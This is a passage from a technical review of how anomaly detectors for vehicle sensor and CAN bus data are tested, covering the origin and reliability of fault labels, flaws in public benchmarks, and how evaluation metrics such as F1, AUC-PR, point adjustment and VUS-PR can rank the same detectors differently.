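A detector can learn from unlabelled driving data, but counting its hits and misses requires test data with labelled anomalies. A wrong label can make a correct alarm count as a false one, or hide a missed fault. Real faults are difficult to collect and label, so most researchers create artificial ones.

### Why real faults are hard to label

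Faults are rare, so a fleet can drive for months and record only one or two failures of a particular sensor. Engineers also rarely know beforehand what an anomaly will look like in the data, as Correia and colleagues note in *PATH*, so they can't easily search the recordings for faults.

The start and end of a known fault may be unclear. If a wheel bearing wears out over three weeks, the workshop knows when it replaced the bearing, but not the day the vibration first became abnormal. If the label starts one week before the repair, an alarm two weeks before it counts as false. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, give the example of a car that crashes and tumbles end over end. It is briefly upright in each rotation, but it would be bizarre to label those moments normal.

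The effects of a fault can also outlast its label. *TimeSeAD* (Wagner, Michels and colleagues, 2023) reports this in WADI, a data set from a water distribution plant. One sensor reacted only after the labelled interval had ended, and another jumped to a level it had never reached in the training data. A detector that flags those readings has detected a real disturbance, but they are counted as false positives.

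Labelling also takes expertise, because someone has to check other channels or the repair record to tell a loose cable from a tyre slipping on ice.

### What vehicle studies use instead

Solaas and colleagues recorded how the 203 papers in their review, which ends in September 2023, obtained their anomalies.

| Source of the anomalies | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes injected into the data | 48 | 24% |
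| Attacks on a vehicle or lab set-up during recording | 41 | 20% |
| Simulated attacks | 28 | 14% |
| Algorithms that generate anomalies | 24 | 12% |
| Real-world anomalies | 11 | 5% |
| No explanation | 50 | 25% |

The counts add up to 202, one short of the total. Even the 11 papers with real-world anomalies mostly dealt with potholes, bumps and cracks in the road, so real faults in a car's own signals were almost absent from this literature. In a quarter of the papers, a reader can't tell whether a good score came from a good detector or from easy anomalies.

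A description such as "real-world data" can also mislead. The review puts 136 papers in that category because their models were trained on recordings from real vehicles, even if the researchers simulated the attacks afterwards, so in many of these studies only the normal driving was real.

### Injected faults

Wang and colleagues tested their car-following filter on injected faults because, they explain, no public data set of connected-car trajectories contained sensor anomalies. At each time step of a recording, their program may randomly start a fault in any healthy sensor. It picks one of four fault types with equal probability and draws a duration of up to 20 steps, or two seconds at ten readings a second.

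| Type | What the program adds to the true reading | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Short | One random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance c | One step |
| Noise | A new random number from such a curve at every step | Up to 20 steps |
| Bias | One random number, the same at every step | Up to 20 steps |
| Gradual drift | A ramp from 0 to a random height of at most c, upwards or downwards | Up to 20 steps |

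The great advantage is that the labels are exact, because the program itself changed the readings. Researchers can also repeat the test on the same drive with larger or smaller faults. But the experimenter then decides how hard the test is, so a score means little unless you know the size of the faults. The AUC-ROC of 0.729 reported earlier for the chi-squared test without the car-following model was for the faintest faults, with c = 0.05. On the same drive, the same detector scored 0.776 with c = 0.1 and 0.906 with c = 1.

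Some faults are labelled exactly but are too small to matter to a driver or control system. With c = 0.05, the standard deviation of a "short" fault is √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and about half of such faults are smaller than 0.15. On a speed signal in metres per second, 0.15 is an error of roughly half a kilometre per hour, lasting a tenth of a second. A detector still loses points for missing it.

Injection also leaves out the car's reaction to the error. Wang and colleagues add the error to existing signals without changing the rest of the drive. In a real car, a speed sensor that read too low could make the cruise control speed the car up, which would change motor torque, battery current and the gap to the car ahead. A two-second drift is also a poor substitute for a steering sensor that goes out of adjustment over a month.

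Experts designed the injected faults in the Mercedes-Benz data of Özer and colleagues more carefully, to match what happens in the field. They let the faults affect several related channels at once and drew the size and duration of each of the six fault types from ranges calibrated for that type. They also kept the faults within each channel's valid operating range, so a simple check for impossible values would find none of them.

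The resulting dataset has 40,000 records, of which 3,574 (8.94%) are anomalous, a far larger share than one would expect in cars on the road. The data summary also counts 14.46% as outliers, so many of the extreme values must come from ordinary driving. At 10 to 100 readings a second, 40,000 records cover only 7 to 67 minutes, although the team collected them over several days and in different places. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how realistic the faults are.

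Some detectors also train on injected faults, learning to separate normal windows from windows that a program has distorted. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction*, explain that this works when the real anomalies resemble the injected ones, but that such detectors generalise poorly to types nobody anticipated. A test that uses the same fault shapes as the training can't reveal this weakness.

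### Simulated faults

In a simulation, a fault can affect the rest of the car. For *PATH*, Correia and colleagues took a model of an electric car from the software company MathWorks and had it drive 33 standard speed profiles, including the WLTP cycles used in fuel consumption tests. They ran each profile 100 times with a random battery temperature between 10 and 30 °C and a random charge between 10% and 100%. The simulation logged 16 signals ten times a second, including motor speed and torque, axle forces, battery current, charge and temperature, both pedals, and the power of the cooling pump. The team discarded runs in which the battery was almost empty, which left 3,273 normal runs.

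To create a fault, the team changed one property of the model and ran the simulation again.

| Fault | Change to the model | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| No regenerative braking | The motor no longer recharges the battery when the car slows | 65 |
| Headwind | 5 m/s of wind against the car | 64 |
| Weak cooling pump | The pump moves 10% less coolant | 24 |
| Weak motor request | The controller requests 10% less torque | 65 |
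| Wrong wheel size | The wheel diameter is 10% larger | 33 |
| Slow driver | The driver reacts four times more slowly | 33 |

With the larger wheel, for example, the motor turns more slowly at the same road speed and needs more torque, so the simulated driver presses the pedal further. An injection program would have to calculate all of these changes itself.

The team also checked that each label corresponded to something in the data. For every faulty run, they simulated a control run with the same starting battery state and no fault, and discarded the faulty run if the two were identical. This left few runs with a weak cooling pump, because in about half of the simulations the battery started below 20 °C and the cooling system played no role. Of the final 3,557 runs, 284 (8%) were anomalous. The team then cut a random piece off the beginning of each run and added a little noise, so that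 a detector couldn't simply compare runs of the same profile second by second.

These labels are about as reliable as labels can be, but some mark conditions that aren't faults in the car, such as a slow driver or a headwind of 5 m/s (18 km/h), which is ordinary weather. These count as anomalies only because the normal runs all use the model's default settings. A detector trained on real driving ought to ignore such a wind. The label also starts when the model changes, which can be before the change has any effect. For example, if the car loses regenerative braking while cruising on a motorway, its signals stay normal until it next slows down.

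### Attacks on a CAN bus

Researchers can attack a real car and know exactly which messages are false, because they sent them. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) sorts the attacks into three families. A fabrication attack adds forged messages to the normal traffic, for example by flooding the bus with high-priority messages so that others can't get through (denial of service), sending random messages (fuzzing), or forging one particular signal. A suspension attack silences a control unit. A masquerade attack silences the real sender and then transmits forged messages under the same identifier and at the same rate.

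The best-known data set, Car-Hacking, comes from a research lab at Korea University. According to *STATGRAPH* (2023), the lab made one normal recording and four attack recordings through the diagnostic port of a real car. The four attacks were denial of service, fuzzing, forged gear values, and forged engine speeds. *can-train-and-test* (2023) identifies the car as a Hyundai Sonata, and lists other data sets from an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio, from a Mercedes ML350, and from laboratory testbeds with no complete car.

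Scores on these data are often almost perfect. In the review by Solaas and colleagues, the best models for Car-Hacking reached 100% accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on all four attacks. On SynCAN, which comes from a testbed, the best F1 was 99.7%.

Such scores are less impressive than they look, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a control unit broadcasts the engine speed 100 times a second. To make the other units accept a false value, an attacker has to drown out the real messages, and sends 1,000 forged ones a second. The message count for that identifier rises from 100 to 1,100 a second, so a program can detect the attack just by counting, without reading the messages or modeling engine speed. In a masquerade attack the count stays at 100, so the detector has to identify the values themselves as wrong.

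Most research has dealt with fabrication attacks, which are easier to detect than masquerade attacks. Koltai and colleagues cite an earlier review of 42 intrusion detectors in which 86% of the work focused on fabrication and 7% on masquerade, though they add that many recent studies have turned to masquerade. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data & Introduction of the ROAD Dataset* (2020) found that the attacks in public data sets were usually too easy to detect to be a real test, and that generally nobody had verified what the attacks did to the vehicle. The paper introduced ROAD as a better alternative, with more than three and a half hours of CAN traffic from one vehicle.

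Training on the attacks themselves can also raise a score. The *STATGRAPH* experiments use 70% of the attack data for training, so the model has already seen the kinds of attack in the test set. This is a much easier task than unsupervised detection. Accidental differences between normal and attack recordings can raise a score too. Koltai and colleagues warn that security data often contain traces of the collection process, and that a model may rely on these instead of on the attack. If a team recorded normal traffic on the road and attacks in a car park, a model could score very well by recognising that the car was parked.

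Reported scores are sometimes wrong. Koltai and colleagues tried to reproduce one widely cited detector and found that its results table appeared to swap the true positives (attacks it caught) and the true negatives (normal messages it let through). The original researchers confirmed the inconsistency. Such a swap can inflate the F1-score. If 100 of 1,000 messages are attacks, and a detector catches 60 of them and raises 10 false alarms, its F1-score is 2·60 / (2·60 + 10 + 40) ≈ 0.71. Swapping the 60 with the 890 normal messages it correctly let through raises the score to 2·890 / (2·890 + 10 + 40) ≈ 0.97.

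A score of 99% on one of these data sets is therefore good evidence that a detector notices a burst of extra messages. It is almost no evidence that the detector would notice a speed sensor that reads 3% too low, because that fault doesn't change the number or timing of messages. Koltai and colleagues also found that the performance of five detectors could vary significantly between seven data sets, so even the evidence about attacks may hold for only one car.

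### Technicians' judgement

*EngineAD*, by Hojjati and colleagues, is a rare public data set with real faults in a vehicle's own signals. Loggers on 25 trucks recorded 13 engine sensors, including pressures, temperatures, fuel rate and rotational speed, from August to February. Technicians then used the sensor traces and maintenance reports to mark which periods were normal and which showed signs of a defect that might lead to engine failure.

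These labels concern what a truck operator wants to know, but they are technicians' judgements, based partly on the same signals that the detector receives. If an early fault leaves no trace that a technician recognises, and no repair report mentions it, it is labelled normal, and detecting it counts as a false alarm. The paper reports no check of how often two technicians agreed.

The way the data was prepared limits what it can test. The team clipped values outside the known operating range, deleted readings they knew were wrong, and filled gaps by linear interpolation. These steps are sensible for studying engine faults, but they remove much of the evidence of sensor faults. To protect the company's proprietary information, the team also used PCA to replace the 13 signals with eight weighted sums. The sums keep at least 95% of the variation, but nobody outside the company can check a label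 against the original signals, such as a pressure curve. Detectors do badly on some of the trucks, and the cause may be a subtle fault or a doubtful label.

### Flaws in the public benchmarks

Developers of anomaly detectors for vehicles also test on data sets from spacecraft, water plants, web services and servers. Özer and colleagues, for example, use server data. Wu and Keogh found four flaws in the most popular of these data sets.

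The first is that many of the anomalies are trivial, by which they mean that a single line of code with basic functions such as a mean or a maximum can find them. Their main line of code compares each step in the signal with recent steps:

|x[t] − x[t−1]| > mean + c · SD + b

The mean and standard deviation (SD) are taken over the last few step sizes, and c and b are constants. Some series need only part of this formula or a variant that keeps the sign of the step. Such formulas solved 316 of the 367 series (86%) in a Yahoo data set, and a fixed limit b was enough for 193 of them. In about half of the NASA spacecraft series, the anomaly differs from the normal values by many orders of magnitude.

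Wu and Keogh searched for the best c and b separately for each series, using the labels, which no one could do for a fault that hasn't happened yet. They agree that the line of code isn't a usable detector, and use the result only as evidence about the data. If one comparison separates the anomalies from everything else, a complicated network's success at the same task doesn't show that its complexity was useful.

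The second flaw is that anomalies are unrealistically dense. In three NASA series, more than half of the test data is one continuous anomaly. Wagner and colleagues found that anomalies make up more than 10% of both NASA data sets and of SWaT, a widely used data set from a water-treatment plant. According to *PATH*, the SWaT test data have 449,919 time steps, of which 12%, or about 54,000, are anomalous. One anomaly in SWaT lasts almost 36,000 steps, so a detector that finds only that anomaly still finds about two thirds of all the anomalous steps.

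The third flaw is wrong labels. A well-known series of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that looked just as unusual, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict the officers involved in Eric Garner's death. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would score zero. They also think the marathon anomaly really comes from the clocks changing that day. In a recording from a Mars rover, a signal freezes three times in nearly the same way, but only one freeze is labelled. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that the labellers may have known things that the data don't show.

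Many recordings end when the machine breaks down, so the anomalies cluster near the end. A program that always flags the last reading is therefore very likely to be right. Wagner and colleagues confirmed that anomalies in both NASA data sets are unevenly placed.

For cars, the most serious problem may be that anomalies in the multichannel benchmarks seldom depend on relations between channels. Wu and Keogh did not study this, since they looked mainly at single channels, but Pinet and colleagues showed it with their count of out-of-range channels. *PATH* similarly reports that looking at one channel is enough to detect 65% of the anomalous time steps in SWaT. It also describes an experiment by other researchers on SWaT, WADI and server data. Methods that treated each channel separately mostly performed better on the original data, but methods that modelled the channels together performed better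 after the researchers injected anomalies involving several channels. A ranking on the original data can therefore be the reverse of the ranking for detecting coordination breaks.

### Attempts to repair the benchmarks

Wu and Keogh argued that researchers should abandon the Yahoo, NASA, server and Numenta data sets, the last of which includes the taxi series. They built the UCR archive as a replacement, with exactly one anomaly in each of its 250 series. They asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none, so they assembled the data themselves.

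The first way was to confirm a faint anomaly with separate evidence. One series measures a patient's pulse, and its anomaly is hard to see, but an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time shows one abnormal heartbeat at that moment. Engineers could label car data in the same way, for example by using a temporary reference sensor to show when the built-in sensor was wrong. The second way was to insert a plausible anomaly. In a recording of the right foot of a person with a limp, one step was replaced with a step from the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could find it after looking carefully.

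Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, which introduced TSB-AD, criticise this archive for its rule of one anomaly per series. Real recordings usually contain several, and Liu and Paparrizos found other suspicious stretches that the archive leaves unlabelled. They also argue against discarding data just because its anomalies are easy, since sophisticated detectors often fail even on those.

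They therefore repaired existing data. They began with 33 public data sets, 13 with one channel and 20 with several, and made 13 more by extracting informative single channels from the multichannel ones. Four people removed series with wrong labels, too many anomalies or similar flaws. Then they ran a set of detectors on what remained. If at least one detector found the labelled anomalies, they took this as a sign of good labels. If none did, they had to decide whether the anomaly was truly difficult, the label needed correcting, or the data lacked the information to reveal it. This left 1,070 series from 40 data sets. Of these, 200 have several channels, and anomalies make up 5.1% of each multichannel series on average. Because so many single-channel series come from UCR and Yahoo, they drew a smaller, balanced sample for the main comparison. *Disjoint or Overlapping* used that sample of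 350 series in 2026.

This is a large improvement, but using detectors to check labels is partly circular. Liu and Paparrizos ranked single channels by how well the best detector did on them and kept the top 40%. This favours anomalies that existing detectors can already find in one channel over faults that exist only in the relation between two. They also state that they relied on a small number of experienced people to inspect the data. The repair adds little driving data, and Hojjati and colleagues note that few existing benchmarks contain anomalies from transport.

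### Faults in the training data

Labels also matter before the test, when someone checks the training recordings for faults. In the baseline tests on *PATH*, clean training data gave better results than contaminated data. The contaminated version has on average 2,371 training runs, about 189 of them faulty, and the clean version has only the 2,182 normal runs. Correia and colleagues trained their powertrain detector, TeVAE, on both versions and tested it on the same data each time.

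| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 413 s |
| Contaminated | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 676 s |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector finds. The numbers are averages over nine training runs, which combine three ways of splitting the data with three random starting points. The detector found about three quarters of the anomalies with clean data, but only half with contaminated data.

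Both rows use the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data, which an engineer without labels couldn't find. With a threshold set from unlabelled data, the F1-scores were 0.63 and 0.02. The results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the clean F1 and 0.08 for the contaminated one. The comparison covers only one detector, and the training and test data contain the same six kinds of fault, which is the worst case for a model that learns by copying. In a real fleet, far fewer than 8% of the recordings may be faulty, so the drop in F1 would probably be smaller, but a manufacturer can't know that share without labelling at least a sample.

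## How is a detector scored?

Once the test data have labels, a researcher compares the detector's alarms with them and summarizes the result as a number. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than twenty such metrics by purpose. The same alarms can score very well on one metric and very badly on another.

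An invented example illustrates the differences. A recording has 1,000 time steps, and one anomaly covers steps 401 to 500. The detector flags 15 steps, five inside the anomaly (441 to 445) and ten outside it (701 to 710).

### Counting time steps

The simplest metrics treat every time step as a separate yes-or-no question, which sorts the steps into four groups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
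| Anomalous steps | 5 true positives (TP) | 95 false negatives (FN) |
| Normal steps | 10 false positives (FP) | 890 true negatives (TN) |

The classic metrics are ratios of these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 5/15 = 0.333

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 5/100 = 0.05

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 10/900 = 0.011

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all steps = 895/1,000 = 0.895

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.087

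Precision and recall here count single time steps. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, explain that neither works alone because a detector that flags every step has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most obvious anomaly has perfect precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller value. The ordinary average in the example would be 0.19, more than twice the F1.

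F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. The more general F-beta lets the researcher choose:

Fβ = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 2, which favours recall, the example scores 0.060, and with β = 0.5, which favours precision, it scores 0.156. The right choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Solaas and colleagues argue that catching anomalies should come first in autonomous vehicles, because an undetected fault can be dangerous. Correia and colleagues favoured precision for their powertrain test bench.

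Counting steps also gives long anomalies more weight, which is why the single longest anomaly in SWaT can decide most of a detector's recall.

### Why accuracy misleads

The detector in the example finds part of the fault and is 89.5% accurate. A detector that never raises an alarm would score higher, at 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 steps are normal.

Accuracy is also misleading on vehicle data, because a detector that never raises an alarm scores higher the rarer the faults are. Özer and colleagues report that 8.94% of the records are anomalous in the Mercedes-Benz recordings with artificial faults, so such a detector is 91% accurate. In the recording they used for their speed tests, the anomaly rate is 2.2%, and the same detector is 97.8% accurate.

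Solaas and colleagues found that 21 of the 203 papers they reviewed reported only accuracy. Accuracy appeared in 86 papers, precision in 73, F1 in 62 and the false positive rate in only 33. Unless a paper that reports only accuracy also states how common its anomalies were, a reader can't tell whether 95% accuracy is better than the score of a detector that never raises an alarm.

### Scoring without a fixed threshold

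All of these ratios change with the threshold. Many papers report the F1 at the threshold that works best on the test labels, as the comparison of clean and contaminated training data did. The area under a curve (AUC) avoids the choice by covering every threshold. As the threshold falls, the detector flags more steps, and both recall and the false positive rate rise. Plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), and plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve:

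AUC-ROC = ∫ recall d(false positive rate)

AUC-PR = ∫ precision d(recall)

AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. The 15 flags in the example aren't enough to calculate either area, because they come from a single threshold.

A smaller example shows how AUC-ROC and AUC-PR differ. Suppose a recording has ten steps, two of them anomalous, and the detector scores one normal step highest, followed by the two anomalous steps and then the other seven normal ones. Each anomalous step outranks seven of the eight normal steps, so AUC-ROC is 7/8 = 0.875. A common method for AUC-PR averages the precision at each anomalous step in the ranking, which gives (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.583. Adding 990 normal steps that score below both anomalous steps raises AUC-ROC to 0.999 but leaves AUC-PR at 0.583, because the precision at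 an anomalous step doesn't depend on the steps ranked below it.

AUC-ROC and AUC-PR can rank detectors differently. Sørbø and Ruocco constructed two detectors for data with 2% anomalies. One had the higher AUC-ROC, but the other was better at strict thresholds, where there are few false alarms, and had a much higher AUC-PR. They consider AUC-PR more informative when anomalies are rare, unless missing one is much worse than a false alarm. However, AUC-PR scores aren't comparable between data sets with different proportions of anomalies, because a random detector's AUC-PR is about equal to that proportion.

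### Counting faults instead of steps

A technician doesn't need a detector to flag all 100 steps of a fault. One alarm may be enough to start an inspection, and this is the reasoning behind point adjustment, the rule that one flagged step makes the whole anomaly count as found. In the example, the five true positives become 100 and the false negatives disappear:

point-adjusted F1 = 2 · 100 / (2 · 100 + 10 + 0) = 0.952

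The score has risen from 0.087 to 0.952, although the detector's alarms haven't changed. A recall of 1 follows from the reasoning, since the technician did receive an alarm. The rise in precision from 0.333 to 0.909 is harder to defend, because two thirds of the flagged steps were false. Sørbø and Ruocco call this a seemingly unintended flaw and point out that it gets worse as anomalies get longer than the alarms. The paper that introduced the method used data with very short anomalies, and later researchers applied it to much longer ones. Such a generous rule also raises the question of how well random alarms would score.

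PA%K makes the rule stricter by adjusting an anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of its steps. With K at 20%, the detector in the example would have to flag 20 steps. It flags only five, so the score is again the unadjusted 0.087. With K at 4%, the score would be 0.952. Yang and colleagues describe another version, which deletes the flags in any anomaly that falls short of K%. With K at 20%, that would lower the score in the example to 0. A paper that reports PA%K needs to state both K and the version.

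Event-based F1, also called segment-wise F1, counts each unbroken anomaly and each unbroken alarm as one event. An anomaly is a true positive if any alarm overlaps it, and an alarm is a false positive if it overlaps no anomaly. The example has one anomaly found and one false alarm, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.667. If the ten false flags had been scattered across the recording as ten separate alarms, precision would have been 1/11 and F1 only 0.167. The lower score is reasonable if a person has to check every alarm, since ten interruptions are more disruptive than one.

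Event-based F1 does not penalize long alarms. A detector that flags the whole recording raises a single alarm that overlaps every anomaly, so its F1 is 1. Sørbø and Ruocco note that anyone who chooses the best threshold afterwards can therefore always reach a perfect score. They recommend composite F1 when one alarm per fault is enough. It combines event recall with the precision of individual steps, which in the example gives 2 · 0.333 · 1 / (0.333 + 1) = 0.5.

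Range-based F1 is adjustable. It gives each anomaly a recall between 0 and 1:

recall of one anomaly = α · E + (1 − α) · g(n) · C

E is 1 if any alarm overlaps the anomaly and 0 otherwise. C is the share of the anomaly that the alarms cover, and the researcher can give more weight to its early or late part. The factor g(n), often 1/n, lowers the score when the detection is split into n separate alarms. Recall is averaged over all anomalies. Precision scores each alarm in a similar way and is averaged over all alarms. In the example, precision is 0.5, because one of the two alarms lies entirely inside the anomaly and the other entirely outside. If α is 0, only coverage counts, so recall is 0.05 and F1 is 0.09. If α is 0.5, recall is 0.525 and F1 is 0.51.

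Yang and colleagues warn that the penalty for splitting can be too harsh. With α at 0 and g(n) = 1/n, a detector that covers 90 of the 100 steps in three pieces has a recall of 0.90/3 = 0.30, the same as a detector that covers 30 steps in one piece. The first detector is more useful to a technician who wants to know how long the fault lasted.

### Credit for near misses

The labels may be off by some time steps, as with a wheel bearing that wears out over weeks. Two widely used metrics allow for this by giving credit to alarms near an anomaly.

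Affiliation-F1 scores a detector by the distance between its flags and the anomalies. It divides the recording into zones, one around each anomaly, with borders halfway between neighbouring anomalies. For each flagged step, precision uses the share of the zone that lies at least as far from the anomaly as that step does, so a flag inside the anomaly gets full credit. Recall uses the distance from each anomalous step to the nearest flag.

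The example has only one anomaly, so its zone is the whole recording. The ten false flags lie about 205 steps from the anomaly. Roughly 49% of the recording is at least that far away, so each false flag gets a credit of 0.49 and precision is about 0.66. Every anomalous step is within 55 steps of a flag, so recall is about 0.95, and affiliation-F1 is about 0.78. At ten readings a second, the false alarm started 20 seconds after the fault had ended, a gap much too long to be explained by an imprecise label. Because anomalies are rare, zones are long, and an alarm can receive substantial credit even when it is far from the fault in practical terms.

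VUS-PR, the metric in the earlier comparison of PaAno with PCA and the Transformers, starts from AUC-PR and softens the edges of the labels. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, explain the calculation. The metric adds a buffer of b steps on each side of every anomaly. A flagged step in the buffer, d steps from the anomaly's edge, gets the label

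ỹ = √(1 − d/(2b))

The label falls from 1 at the edge to 0.71 at the end of the buffer. If b is 20 and the detector flags a step ten steps after the anomaly ends, that step counts as 0.87 of a true positive and 0.13 of a false one. The metric also multiplies recall by the share of anomalies that the detector hits at least once, so a detector can't do well by covering one long anomaly and missing all the others. It then calculates the area under the precision-recall curve for every buffer length from 0 to a maximum L and averages the results:

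VUS-PR = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_b AUC-PR_b

A buffer of 20 steps doesn't help with the false alarm in the example, which is too far from the anomaly. It greatly improves the result for a detector that raises its score shortly before or after the labelled interval.

The choice of L still matters, because every anomaly gets the same buffers and a short one may get a buffer much longer than itself. In an example from Sylligardos and colleagues, LOF's anomaly score stays flat except near the three labelled anomalies, while SAND's varies across the whole recording and causes a false alarm. AUC-PR nevertheless ranks SAND first, at 0.225 against 0.198, and VUS-PR with L = 20 scores the two similarly, at 0.689 and 0.608. Their proposed replacement, AutoVUS, chooses a buffer for each anomaly and detector according to how much it improves on random scores. It gives LOF 0.605 and SAND 0.261. This is a clear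 improvement in this example, but a buffer that depends on the detector is harder to interpret as a property of the labels.

### The metrics disagree on vehicle data

An experiment on real driving shows how much the choice matters. *Surprised by Attention* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) tested 14 detectors on a Mercedes-Benz recording with 19 channels and 80,000 time steps. The second half, used for testing, contains 30 labelled anomalies lasting 1 to 292 steps. The paper's own detector, AxonAD, adds a check on relations between channels to an ordinary reconstruction score. LSTMAD and TFTResidual are forecasters, and SISVAE and VSVAE are variational autoencoders.

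| Detector | AUC-PR | AUC-ROC | VUS-PR | Point-adjusted F1 | Event-F1 | Range-F1 | Affiliation-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxonAD | 0.285 | 0.702 | 0.157 | 0.533 | 0.420 | 0.328 | 0.715 |
| LSTMAD | 0.082 | 0.651 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.255 | 0.139 | 0.723 |
| SISVAE | 0.128 | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.270 | 0.231 | 0.225 | 0.699 |
| VSVAE | 0.100 | 0.617 | 0.065 | 0.214 | 0.188 | 0.262 | 0.730 |
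| TFTResidual | 0.071 | 0.644 | 0.070 | 0.424 | 0.164 | 0.110 | 0.752 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.041 | 0.472 | 0.044 | 0.140 | 0.086 | 0.195 | 0.682 |

AxonAD has more than three times LSTMAD's AUC-PR, yet the two tie on point-adjusted F1. TFTResidual is best on affiliation-F1 but worse than LSTMAD on every other metric. Affiliation-F1 hardly separates the 14 detectors, which all score between 0.68 and 0.752. The four F1 columns use the threshold that gives each detector its best result on the labels, so those scores are upper limits.

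AxonAD leads or ties on six of the seven metrics, which is fairly strong evidence that it is the best of the group on this recording. How much better it is depends on what an engineer wants to know, because the size of the improvement varies widely by metric. Its extra check appears to achieve nothing if only point-adjusted F1 is reported, but looks like a breakthrough if only AUC-PR is.

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, examined the disagreement between metrics mathematically by defining nine properties that a metric ought to have. For example, the score should rise when a detector finds one more anomaly, and fall when it raises a false alarm or a second alarm for a fault it has already reported. If two detectors differ only in when they first detect a fault, the earlier one should score higher. None of the 37 metrics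 they checked, all of which evaluate a detector's alarms rather than its anomaly scores, had all nine properties. They then designed two metrics that do, LARM and ALARM.

The proof is useful only if its assumptions hold, and the first is that the labels are correct. If they are, the time of a false alarm shouldn't matter, so the researchers made this one of the nine properties. Any metric that gives credit for near misses is designed to violate this property. Wagner and colleagues reply that whoever builds the data set should resolve doubts about the labels. That is realistic for injected faults, whose labels are exact, so a strict metric suits them. It is much less realistic for the truck data, which suits a tolerant metric because its labels rest on technicians' judgement.

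### How late the alarm comes

In the example, the fault starts at step 401 and the first correct flag comes at step 441, so the detection delay is 40 steps, or four seconds at ten readings a second. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 111 metres in that time. If the same five flags had come at steps 401 to 405, the precision, recall, point-wise F1, point-adjusted F1 and event-based F1 would all have been the same.

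Some metrics account for detection delay. The delay-thresholded version of point adjustment counts an anomaly as found only if the detector flags one of the anomaly's first k steps. With k = 10, the example scores 0, but it would score 0.952 if the same five flags came at the start of the fault. The NAB score, from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, rewards each detected anomaly less the later its first flag comes, and subtracts points for false alarms. Sørbø and Ruocco found that it favours early detection only slightly. Range-based F1 can also be configured to favour early flags.

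Few vehicle studies report any of this. Solaas and colleagues found that 18 of the 203 papers they reviewed reported a detection latency, with values from 0.06 to 6,000 milliseconds. The range is so wide that the papers probably measured different things. The lowest value, from an experiment on the Car-Hacking data, is shorter than the gap of about 0.25 milliseconds between neighbouring messages in a raw CAN bus capture. It is therefore more likely to be the time needed to process a message than the time from the start of an attack to the alarm.

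### A view of the future

Benchmarks can also make a detector look faster than it would be on the road. AxonAD judges windows of 100 steps. In live use, the score of a window belongs to the window's last step, because the car can't calculate it any earlier. The benchmark software, however, needs one score for every time step, and Özer and colleagues followed its convention of assigning each window's score to the middle of the window:

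position = t − ⌊(T − 1)/2⌋ = t − 49

Here t is the last step of the window and T = 100 is its length. The score at step 400 therefore depends on readings up to step 449, which a live monitor would not have yet. At 10 to 100 readings a second, this 49-step look-ahead lasts about half a second to five seconds.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose the same anomaly spans steps 401 to 500, and a different detector raises an alarm whenever at least 30 of the 100 steps in its window are anomalous. The first window that triggers an alarm ends at step 430 and the last at step 570.

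| Where the score goes | Steps flagged | True positives | False positives | Point-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step of the window (live) | 430 to 570 | 71 | 70 | 0.59 |
| Middle of the window (benchmark) | 381 to 521 | 100 | 41 | 0.83 |

The detector is identical in both rows. In the benchmark, its alarm seems to start 20 steps before the fault, but the driver or the car's software would receive it 29 steps after the fault began. Özer and colleagues state that the shift serves only the benchmark and that the detector never uses later readings. The convention is reasonable for finding faults in recorded data, where a technician wants to know when the fault happened, not when the computer detected it. But the resulting score overstates how well a live monitor's alarms would match the fault in time. The shift probably matters less when comparing detectors that use similar windows.

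Detectors that combine overlapping windows have a related problem. TeVAE, the powertrain detector, averages the estimates from every window that contains a time step, so the final average can arrive up to 128 seconds after that step. Correia and colleagues compared this with using only the last value of each window, which involves no such wait once the first window is full. The results were almost the same, with an F1 of 0.70 for averaging and 0.72 for the last value, and average delays of 418 and 412 seconds. The delays are surprisingly similar, probably because the team measured them from the flagged step's position in the recording, which leaves out the time spent waiting for later windows. If so, using the last value is clearly better for live monitoring.

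### Metrics for a monitor that can stop the test

Correia and colleagues proposed a set of metrics for that test bench, where an alarm may lead someone to stop the test. They count whole recordings rather than time steps, and only the first flagged step in each recording matters. A normal recording with any flag is a false positive, and a faulty recording with no flag is a false negative. A faulty recording also counts as a false positive if the first flag comes before the model could have received any faulty reading, which prevents a lucky early alarm from counting as a success. Precision, recall and F1 are then calculated from these counts as usual.

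The second metric is the average detection delay over all faulty recordings:

δ = |t_p − t_gt|

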